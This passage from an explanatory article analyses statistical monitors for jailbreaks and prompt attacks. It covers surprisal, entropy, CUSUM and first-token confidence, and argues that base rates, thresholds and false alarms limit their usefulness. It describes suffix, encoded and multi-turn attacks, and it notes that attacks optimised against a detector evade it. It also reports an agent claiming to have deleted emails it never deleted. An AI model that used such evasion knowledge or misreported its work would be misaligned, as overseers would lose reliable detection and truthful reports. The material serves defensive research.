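L(x) is the length of the compressed file in bits, and both terms are divided by the number of values in the image. A flat grey square has low surprisal but also compresses to a very small file, so its simplicity no longer lowers its score. A positive score means that the general-purpose compressor encoded the image in fewer bits than the specialised model did. The table shows the AUROC for two models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, before and after the correction.

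| Images to detect | Glow, surprisal | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, surprisal | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| Varied photographs (TinyImageNet) | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| Photographs of other things (CIFAR-100) | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
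| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction works best when the anomalies differ from the normal images in complexity. CIFAR-100 photographs have the same size and style as those in CIFAR-10 but show different objects, and PixelCNN++ is still close to guessing when it tries to separate the two, even with the correction. The last row should be 0.5, since those images are normal. With Glow it rises to 0.618, so a threshold set on the training images would probably flag more new photographs than its developer intended.

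Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, found that both corrections worked much less well on variational autoencoders, which compress each image into a short code and rebuild it from that code. The likelihoods of different datasets are closer together under these models. House numbers scored 0.49 bits per value better than photographs, compared with 1.40 under Glow.

Xiao and colleagues compare the model with a copy adjusted to the single input being tested. They retune the part that encodes that input, keep the rest fixed, and measure how much the log-likelihood rises. A normal image should gain little, because training has already fitted the model to images like it. The method raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.161 to 0.876, but it requires running an optimisation for every image.

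All these methods supply the second likelihood that Bayes' rule requires and raw surprisal lacks. But a background model or a compressor describes data in general rather than attacks, so the scores still measure how unusual an input is, not how harmful it is.

### Neighbouring tokens

A rare surname is usually an isolated spike in surprisal, whereas an adversarial suffix consists of many improbable tokens in a row. Hu, Wu and colleagues, in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, use this difference to mark the part of a prompt that belongs to an attack. They give each token i a label cᵢ, which is 0 for normal and 1 for adversarial, and choose the labels that minimise

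Σ −[(1 − cᵢ) log p₀,ᵢ + cᵢ log p₁,ᵢ] + λ Σ |cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ| + μ Σ cᵢ

Here p₀,ᵢ is the token's probability under a small language model such as GPT-2, and p₁,ᵢ is its probability if all printable symbols were equally likely. Labeling a token normal therefore adds its surprisal to the total penalty, while labeling it adversarial adds a fixed amount. The λ term penalizes every switch between labels, and the μ term increases the penalty for every adversarial label.

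Suppose each token labelled adversarial adds 10 bits, each token labelled normal adds its surprisal, and each switch between labels adds 8 bits. The labelling with the lowest total is chosen. A surname with 14 bits of surprisal in the middle of a sentence stays normal, because relabelling it would replace those 14 bits with 10 + 8 + 8 = 26. Suppose a prompt instead ends in six tokens with surprisals of 15, 16, 6, 17, 15 and 14 bits. Labelling them all normal gives 83 bits, while labelling them all adversarial gives 60 + 8 = 68, so the adversarial label is chosen. The third token gets that label too, although it is quite predictable, because making it an exception would save 4 bits but add 16 for two more switches.

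This finds the optimal labelling in time proportional to the length of the prompt. A second version of the method gives each token a probability of being adversarial instead of a yes-or-no label. In an example that the forum post reproduces, the method cleanly separates a request from its suffix, even though each contains both high- and low-surprisal tokens.

The method can also mark harmless text that contains long improbable runs. An access key of ten tokens with 15 bits each would take 150 bits to encode as normal text and 116 as an attack, so the method would mark it. It would miss a fluent attack suffix, because the suffix's tokens take fewer bits to encode as normal text than as random symbols.

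Some attack programs now build fluent suffixes from tokens that are both effective and probable. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, try to catch these suffixes by tracking only entropy and ignoring surprisal. They observed that the suffixes often keep the model more uncertain about the next token than ordinary requests do, even when each token that follows is plausible.

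Their baseline is the system prompt. They take the median of the entropies there and a robust measure of their spread, then convert the entropy at each token of the user's message into a standardised value Z. A running total adds up these values:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k)

The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. This rule, called CUSUM (for cumulative sum), dates from the 1950s and detects lasting shifts. With k = 0, a run of 30 tokens that each lie half a unit above the baseline brings W to 15. A single spike of 5 soon disappears from W if the following tokens lie below the baseline.

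The test used 1,012 attacks from five programs and 1,012 harmless prompts. With LLaMA-2-7B, the new method had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.46 for perplexity. Perplexity could not have done well, because the researchers had selected harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of the fluent attacks. Perplexity in short windows is a better comparison. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.74 at the best window size, compared with 0.82 for the new method. Flagging every prompt would score 0.67, because half the prompts were attacks.

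The method also placed 79.6% of its alarms inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for windowed perplexity. Using it to decide which prompts a larger safety model should check reduced calls to that model by 17% to 22% on mostly harmless traffic. However, with k = 0, random ups and downs can add up over a long prompt, so length alone can raise the score.

The forum post found similar entropies in requests and suffixes, which seems to conflict with this result. But it tested unreadable suffixes on GPT-2, while the newer study tested models with system prompts, mostly on attacks designed to be fluent. If fluent suffixes do raise entropy, subtracting entropy from surprisal would make them harder to detect.

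### The usual spread of surprisals

Another option is to ask whether an average surprisal is normal for the data, whether it is too high or too low. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues flags a batch of M inputs if

| (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H | > ε

They estimate H as the average surprisal of the training data and set ε by drawing many random batches from normal data not used in training. Unlike a one-sided rule, the test would flag a run of 100 heads from the biased coin.

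The table shows how many batches the test flagged. It flagged between 1% and 5% of batches of new normal images.

| Model and training images | Test images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, clothing | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet photographs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 2% | 20% | 74% |
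| PixelCNN, clothing | Letters (NotMNIST) | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Larger batches make small differences easier to detect because the spread of an average shrinks with the square root of the batch size, M. But a monitor often has to evaluate a single prompt, and pooling several requires knowing that they come from the same source.

Pooling doesn't help if the averages are equal. PixelCNN gave pictures of letters almost the same likelihoods as pictures of clothing, so the test could not separate them at any batch size. The same thing happened when Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on faces and tested it on CIFAR photographs. With a CIFAR-10 model and CIFAR-100 images, the test flagged only about 20% of 150-image batches.

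Hyndman and Frazier (2026), in *Anomaly detection using surprisals*, use the whole distribution of surprisals and not just its average. Their score is the probability that a normal observation is at least as surprising as the one at hand:

pᵢ = Pr(S ≥ sᵢ)

If only 0.5% of normal prompts are at least as surprising as a given prompt, that prompt's score is 0.005. A monitor that flags every score below α will flag a fraction α of normal prompts, so the developer can choose the false positive rate directly without having to guess what a perplexity of 1,000 means.

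The simplest way to estimate p is to count how many observed surprisals are at least as high. This works even with a wrong model, if it ranks the most surprising observations correctly. In one experiment, a bell curve gave the same estimates as the correct, skewed distribution because it ranked the extreme values identically. The ranking can be wrong if the model assumes that skewed data are symmetric, or that data with two peaks have only one.

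Counting also takes a lot of data when α is small. Hyndman and Frazier guarantee, with 95% confidence, that probabilities estimated from n observations are off by at most √(ln 40 / 2n). For 10,000 observations that is 1.4 percentage points, too coarse to guarantee a false positive rate of 0.1%. Getting within 0.1 points would take about 1.8 million observations. For rare events they therefore fit a curve to the largest surprisals, which needs fewer observations but adds assumptions about the shape of the tail.

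As with Bishop's threshold, this sets the false positive rate but not the recall. If the surprisals of fluent jailbreaks have the same distribution as those of harmless prompts, a monitor with α = 0.01 will flag 1% of each, and an alarm will not be evidence of an attack. With a CIFAR-10 model, a monitor with the same α would flag 1% of new photographs and probably a smaller share of images of house numbers. The conversion also preserves the ranking of the inputs, so it doesn't change the AUROC.

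An example from Hyndman and Frazier shows that an observation can be rare without being important. In records of 97,649 Test cricket innings, the most anomalous batter is the England player Jimmy Anderson, who finished 114 of his 265 innings without being dismissed. Their model predicted about 39. The anomaly is real but has an innocent explanation, since Anderson batted near the end of the order and defended well, so his team's innings often ended before anyone got him out.

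Hyndman and Frazier's other example uses French death rates by age and sex from 1816 to 1999. With α = 0.01, about 316 of the 31,648 values would raise alarms even if nothing unusual had happened. They therefore kept an alarm only if at least three age groups of the same sex were anomalous in the same year. Most of the 289 remaining alarms fall in years of war or epidemic, such as the cholera outbreak of 1832 and the First World War. The three-group rule made the alarms more meaningful, and it came from knowledge of how wars and epidemics kill, not from the surprisals.

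The method can also use a separate distribution for each kind of prompt. A company could compare a Finnish prompt only with other Finnish prompts and a short message only with other short messages. Each group would then have the same false positive rate, whereas simpler perplexity filters produce rates that differ widely between languages. At α = 0.01, an attack would still trigger an alarm only if it were more surprising than 99% of the prompts in its group.

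### The model's response

Even when a jailbreak is fluent, a chat model's training can pull it towards both answering and refusing. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, look for signs of this conflict in the first token of the response. They flag a prompt if the most probable first token has a low probability.

They make two changes to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts more clearly. They put an instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" before the prompt, which tends to raise confidence more for harmless prompts than for jailbreaks. They also divide the model's raw token scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. This can change which of two responses looks more confident. With raw scores of 10, 9 and 1, the top token has a probability of 73%, compared with 79% for scores of 10, 8 and 8. At a temperature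 of 2, the first set gives the higher probability, 62% compared with 58%.

The table compares the AUROC of prompt perplexity with that of first-token confidence. Both confidence columns include the temperature adjustment. AutoDAN generates readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, and Cipher has the model communicate in code.

| Attack | Chat model | Perplexity | Confidence | Confidence with instruction |
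|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Llama 2 7B | 0.817 | 0.887 | 0.958 |
| AutoDAN | Vicuna 7B | 0.745 | 0.171 | 0.796 |
| AutoDAN | Vicuna 13B | 0.789 | 0.047 | 0.937 |
| AutoDAN | Guanaco 13B | 0.770 | 0.771 | 0.747 |
| Cipher | Llama 2 7B | 0.007 | 0.964 | 0.990 |
| Cipher | Vicuna 13B | 0.026 | 0.303 | 0.888 |

Confidence detects the Cipher attacks far better than perplexity, which ranks almost all of them as less suspicious than harmless prompts because of their fixed format. But without the added instruction, confidence ranks AutoDAN prompts the wrong way round on Vicuna, where they produce more confident openings than harmless prompts do. This is probably because AutoDAN optimises its prompts to make a particular harmful reply likely, including its first token. Harmless prompts can also produce low confidence. A request for a story, for example, has many good opening words.

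The instruction corrects the ranking on Vicuna, but an attacker who knows about the detector can design attacks to evade it. When Chen and colleagues optimised attacks against both Vicuna 7B and the detector, the AUROC fell to 0.476. Attacks optimised on other models were much easier to detect, with AUROCs of about 0.9.

Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, extend the idea to the first ten tokens. Their system, SENTRY, first searches the response for typical refusal phrases, and treats the attack as a failure if it finds one. Otherwise it computes

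score = Σ −ln p(xᵢ | prompt, earlier tokens) × Rᵢ

The weight Rᵢ depends on how much the meaning of the sentence changes without token i, and the weights sum to 1. The score, which the paper calls an entropy, is a weighted average of surprisals. Because the model always picks its most probable token in this test, a high score means even its best option was not very probable. Unlike semantic entropy, which needs several complete answers, SENTRY needs only the start of one.

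On Llama 3 8B, typical scores were 0.15 for harmless prompts and 0.44 for jailbreaks. SENTRY caught all the successful jailbreaks with 72% precision. The test had 50 jailbreaks, 50 harmless prompts and 50 openly harmful requests, so these figures imply about 19 false alarms among the other 100 prompts. The method inherently produces many false alarms, because its threshold is the score that a quarter of harmless prompts exceed.

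The signal was again reversed on Vicuna, with typical scores of 0.19 for harmless prompts and 0.16 for jailbreaks, and recall was only 33%. Plain average surprisal, without weights for meaning, reached a recall of 60%. Rubenbauer and colleagues suggest that their method depends on safety training, which Vicuna largely lacks. If a model readily answers harmful requests, there is no conflict for the method to detect. The labels for Vicuna are also less reliable, because it has no standard refusal phrase that a keyword search could find.

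The jailbreaks in this test had conspicuous features, such as colour names inserted between the words of a request. The responses to them may be uncertain partly because the prompts are so odd. Testing SENTRY on jailbreaks in ordinary prose, and on harmless prompts with the same odd formatting, would help to separate the effect of the formatting from the effect of the jailbreak itself.

### Adding up evidence over a conversation

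Even a likelihood ratio that compares harmful with harmless text directly can fail, as Pratap and colleagues found with a monitor for whole conversations. They split harmful tasks over four turns. After each turn, a scorer rated how harmful the conversation looked, and the monitor converted the rating into a log-likelihood ratio:

ℓ = log [P(rating | harmful) / P(rating | harmless)]

It then added up these values with the CUSUM rule. For a given rate of false alarms, CUSUM is in a precise sense the fastest way to detect a change, but only if ℓ is positive on average during attacks and negative on average otherwise. The totals soon separate if ℓ averages +1 per turn in attacks and −1 in other conversations, but if it averages zero in both, more turns add only noise.

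Across 6,000 conversations with six open models, the results were as follows:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreak | 306 | 2,220 | 12.1% |
| No successful jailbreak | 523 | 2,951 | 15.1% |

Dividing the recall by the false positive rate gives 0.8, so an alarm was evidence against a successful jailbreak. Successful jailbreaks made up 42.1% of all conversations but only 36.9% of those with an alarm. Alarm rates also did not track how often attacks on each model succeeded. Attacks succeeded in 75.7% of conversations with DeepSeek-R1 and 21.0% of those with Gemma 4, but set off alarms in 12.7% and 26.8%, respectively.

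The individual turns were polite and looked harmless, so their ratings were about the same whether or not the attack succeeded. The poor result may come partly from how Pratap and colleagues counted. Their conversations without a successful jailbreak seem to include attacks that the model resisted, and an alarm on one of those would have identified a real attempt.

The figures also pool results from two scorers, one based on keywords and one on a language model, which may have failed for different reasons. The researchers who proposed this kind of monitor had reported a 93% success rate on another set of split-up tasks. According to Pratap and colleagues, the individual steps in that set looked more suspicious, which would have given the monitor some suspicion to add up across steps.

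## How many alarms would be false in real use?

If attacks are rare, most alarms will be false, even from a monitor that does well in tests. Suppose one in every 10,000 prompts is an attack, and a monitor catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless prompts. More than 99% of its alarms will be false. False alarms become even more common if the monitor checks every turn of a conversation, or if real users write differently from the people whose prompts the developer used to set the threshold.

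### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose that 100 of a million prompts are attacks. This rate is an assumption, and the real one will differ between services. The monitor catches 90 of the attacks, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless prompts, which is 9,999. Its precision is

90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%.

NVIDIA reports 98% recall and a false positive rate of 0.04% for its suffix rule. At those rates, 100 attacks among a million inputs would produce 98 true alarms and about 400 false ones, a precision of about 20%. The table shows how precision changes with the assumed attack rate.

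| Attacks among all prompts | 90% recall, 1% false positives | 98% recall, 0.04% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 20% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 71% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 96% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.96% |

At an attack rate of 1 in 10,000, the likelihood ratio must be about 10,000 for half the alarms to be correct. With 90% recall, that requires a false positive rate of 0.009%. If one harmless prompt in 1,000 contains an access key, and this limits the ratio to 1,000, precision cannot exceed about 9%.

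The argument comes from computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. A detector that caught all 20 records with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would also raise about ten false alarms, so two thirds of its alarms would be right. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be right. Axelsson expected security staff to learn to ignore such a system, even if they had time to investigate every alarm. Axelsson also described the base rates as subjective and said that somebody should measure them.

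Measuring a low base rate is hard because false positives distort the count. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would label 10,089 of the million prompts as attacks, about 100 times the true number. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends a standard correction:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

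The correction is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If the true rate is 1% but the developer believes it is 0.99%, the estimated attack rate is 0.021%, about twice the true 0.01%. Some researchers therefore take a base rate from another source. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict unethical actions, assumes 8%, an estimate of how often users send malicious queries. The paper acknowledges that this is only a proxy for how often models misbehave.

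The same arithmetic applies to checks for errors. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools for finding faulty citations. At an assumed error rate of 2%, GPT-5.1 had a precision of 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 citations it flagged would be fine.

### Why a high AUROC can hide the problem

AUROC ignores the base rate, and it also gives little weight to the thresholds that matter when attacks are rare. It equals the average recall over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%. If an operator can tolerate a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, only the first thousandth of that range is relevant, and recall there can change the AUROC by at most 0.001.

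Suppose detector A catches no attacks at false positive rates below 1% and all of them above that. Its AUROC is 0.99. Detector B catches 60% of attacks without any false alarms but is no better than guessing on the rest, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. If a million prompts include 100 attacks and an operator can tolerate only 100 false alarms, A would catch none of the attacks and B would catch 60.

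*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from testing jailbreak detectors on twelve kinds of attack. With Llama 2, a detector called MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and harmful prompts, had a mean AUROC of 0.935. Perplexity in short windows had 0.574, not far above guessing. But with thresholds set for a false positive rate of 1%, perplexity caught 17.1% of attacks on average and MTK caught 12.5%. Perplexity's poor results on fluent attacks lowered its AUROC, but it was still useful at a strict threshold because it caught every example of one suffix attack. MTK did better than perplexity on the other three models, though it never caught more than 37% of attacks at this false positive rate.

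Deception probes can have the same problem. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks with complications such as broken tools or conflicting orders, then compared the agents' reports with what they had done. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro deleted no emails because it had used up its query quota, but reported deleting all the eligible ones. The researchers replayed transcripts through a smaller open model and trained a probe on that model's activations to detect such false claims.

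The probe had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 1% of neutral turns, it caught 18.9% of the runs with false claims. At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. There were only 37 such runs, so the 56.8% represents 21 runs and is compatible with a true recall from about 41% to 71%.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) found a more extreme case with a probe that predicts whether an agent will follow instructions planted by an attacker. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold chosen to keep false alarms within 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed such instructions.

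### More checks, more false alarms

A false positive rate is incomplete without its unit. If each check has a probability p of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22.6% for five checks, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty. The same formula gave a 99.3% chance of at least one tail token in 500 tokens from a perfect model.

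In practice the checks may not be independent. If one user pastes code into every message, the false alarms may all fall in that user's conversation. Gao points out that, without assuming independence, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks can be anywhere from p to np, where p is the chance for each check. Ten checks at 5% each could therefore raise false alarms in between 5% and 50% of harmless conversations.

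AgentDecept reports false positive rates per turn but recall per run, and its runs averaged 16 turns. If turns were independent, the 2% threshold would produce at least one false alarm in about 28% of honest runs of that length. Precision would then depend heavily on how often the monitored agent deceives. Zhang and colleagues judged 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs deceptive, but only 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's. If the probe worked equally well on both, about 40% of its alarms would be correct for Gemini and 3.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

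An operator who wants false alarms in at most 1% of ten-turn conversations can allow a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per turn, which keeps the total within 1% whether or not the turns are independent. A less conservative method is to take the highest score in each harmless conversation and set the threshold so that only 1% of those scores exceed it. Either way, the stricter threshold reduces recall. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe for detecting leaks by AI agents. With a threshold set per episode, the probe caught 26% of the leaking episodes by their first leak, far fewer than with a threshold set per call.

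Requiring several flagged tokens in a row also removes isolated false alarms. This allows a lower threshold for each token at the same false alarm budget. However, *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) found that the first alarm came no earlier, because the monitor had to wait for the run of flagged tokens to finish.

### When the threshold no longer fits

Developers often set thresholds on curated prompts, which tend to be tidier than real users' prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for windowed perplexity to flag 5% of a curated set of instructions, then applied them to two collections of real user prompts. Across four models, the filter flagged 12% to 17% of the prompts in one collection and about 16% in the other. If precision is already low, roughly tripling the false alarms cuts it to about a third, assuming the attack rate and recall stay the same.

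Setting the thresholds on real prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 5%, but it reduced average recall (the share of attacks caught) from 34% to 25% with Llama 2 and from 23% to 12% with Vicuna. The original thresholds caught more attacks partly because they flagged more prompts than intended.

A new task can cause larger shifts. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained detectors on records of the tools that agents used, such as email and payment programs. When they tested one detector on a domain whose tools were not in its training data, its false positive rate rose from 12–32%, depending on the domain, to 50–72%. Resetting the threshold with 200 unlabelled records from the new domain lowered the rate only to 22–31%.

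In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), a conversation monitor flagged all 120 ordinary conversations in a sample when its threshold came from one dataset, and none of about 1,000 when it came from another. Neither result is much evidence about the score itself, since a badly chosen threshold can make any score flag everything or nothing.

Updating the monitored model can also change how often a probe raises alarms. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts a probe as damaged if an update at least doubles its false positive rate or cuts it by half or more. A drop counts as damage because the probe may also have become less likely to flag attacks.

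### Who gets the false alarms?

Some users can get many more false alarms than others, even if the overall false positive rate stays at its target. The word-pair filter is the most extreme measured case among surprise-based filters. It flagged most requests in Finnish but hardly any of the same requests in English.

Monitors that don't use surprisal can also depend on language, but the measured effects are smaller. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested 19 models that decide whether an agent's next action is safe, translating only the user's request and leaving the action unchanged. Nemotron 3.5 30B blocked 5.0 percentage points more harmless actions when the request was in Amharic and 4.7 points more in German, but hardly any more in French. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same decisions in every language. The effect on a single request can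 be much larger than the average. Translating one request into Turkish raised the share of its steps that one model blocked from 12% to 92%.

Yang compared perplexity across dialects but did not run a filter. Yang also found that in 93% of pairs, models had higher average entropy on the African American English version than on the Standard American English version. Subtracting entropy from surprisal might therefore remove part of the difference between dialects, but nobody has tested this on a filter.

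Moving a single threshold may not make false-alarm rates equal across dialects. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that a toxicity classifier wrongly flagged harmless posts in African American English more often than those in Standard American English at every threshold except the extremes.

Detectors of machine-written text flag low surprisal rather than high, so their false alarms can fall on different writers. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 such detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT existed. A detector based on raw log-likelihood flagged 99.8% of them, while Binoculars, which compares surprisal with an expected value, flagged 0.0%. The raw detector still flagged 99.9% after native speakers had edited the manuscripts, so its threshold seems unsuited to academic prose in general, not just to non-native writers' style.

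### Block, check again or ask a person

If an operator blocks every prompt that the monitor with 0.9% precision flags, it refuses 111 harmless prompts for each attack it stops. This makes sense only if letting an attack through does at least 111 times as much damage as refusing a harmless prompt.

A second detector can examine only the flagged prompts, so a slow but accurate one is practical. If it also has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, it would flag 81 of the 90 detected attacks and about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. Precision would rise from 0.9% to about 45%, but overall recall would fall from 90% to 81%.

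Two surprise-based checks rarely have independent errors, because the same features of a text raise its surprisal under both. An access key or a paragraph of Finnish is likely to be improbable to two different reference models. Suppose both filters flag the one harmless prompt in 1,000 that contains an access key, and their other errors are independent:

| Errors on harmless prompts | Attacks flagged by both | Harmless prompts flagged by both | Precision |
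|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Shared on 0.1% of prompts, otherwise independent | 81 | 1,081 | 7% |
| Identical | 81 | 9,999 | 0.8% |

If two checks share a weakness that affects only one harmless prompt in 1,000, most of the benefit of adding the second is lost. A second check that judges meaning should do better, because an access key has no harmful meaning. Its false alarms would tend to come from different prompts, such as harmless questions about poison. But a different method may not improve detection. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, the probe alone caught 10 of 38 leaking episodes, while its best combination with a text-based detector caught 9 at the same limit on false alarms.

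Having people review the alarms avoids automatic refusals but takes a lot of work. At two minutes each, the 10,089 alarms would take 336 hours to review, compared with six hours for the 181 that remain after an independent second check. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security operations centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks. Another 27% were attempted attacks that had failed, and 49% correctly matched a detection rule but had a legitimate business explanation. To recognise alerts in this last group, reviewers need context as well as the alert itself, because the rule matched correctly.

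### What an evaluation has to report

Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of agent monitors and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. None of the evaluations varied that share. To estimate how many alarms would be false in use, an operator needs several other figures as well:

- Recall at a fixed false alarm budget, separately for each kind of attack. With Llama 2, MTK caught 11% of one suffix attack at a measured false positive rate of 5.4% and all of it at 7.6%, so a small change in the budget can decide the result.
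- False positive rates for hard benign cases, meaning harmless cases that resemble attacks. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors flagged 12% of ordinary harmless records and 39% of hard ones. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless records were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard.
- Results by domain, language and group of users, with the threshold fixed beforehand. The measured false positive rate should appear next to the intended one. In Gao's test, thresholds meant to give 10% produced 18.7% to 20.0%.
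- The unit of every rate, such as a token, a turn or a whole conversation.
- Precision at several base rates, with a statement that these are assumptions.

The number of independent harmless cases also matters. If a monitor raises no alarms on m such cases, its developer can be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most α only if

m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α).

Showing that a monitor's false alarm rate is no higher than 5% takes 59 harmless cases without a false alarm, and showing the same for 0.04% takes about 7,500. Ten turns from one conversation do not count as ten cases, because they are not independent. In the example of one attack per 10,000 prompts, the rate must be no higher than 0.009% for half the alarms to be right. To show that a monitor meets that limit, a developer would need about 33,000 harmless cases without a false alarm.
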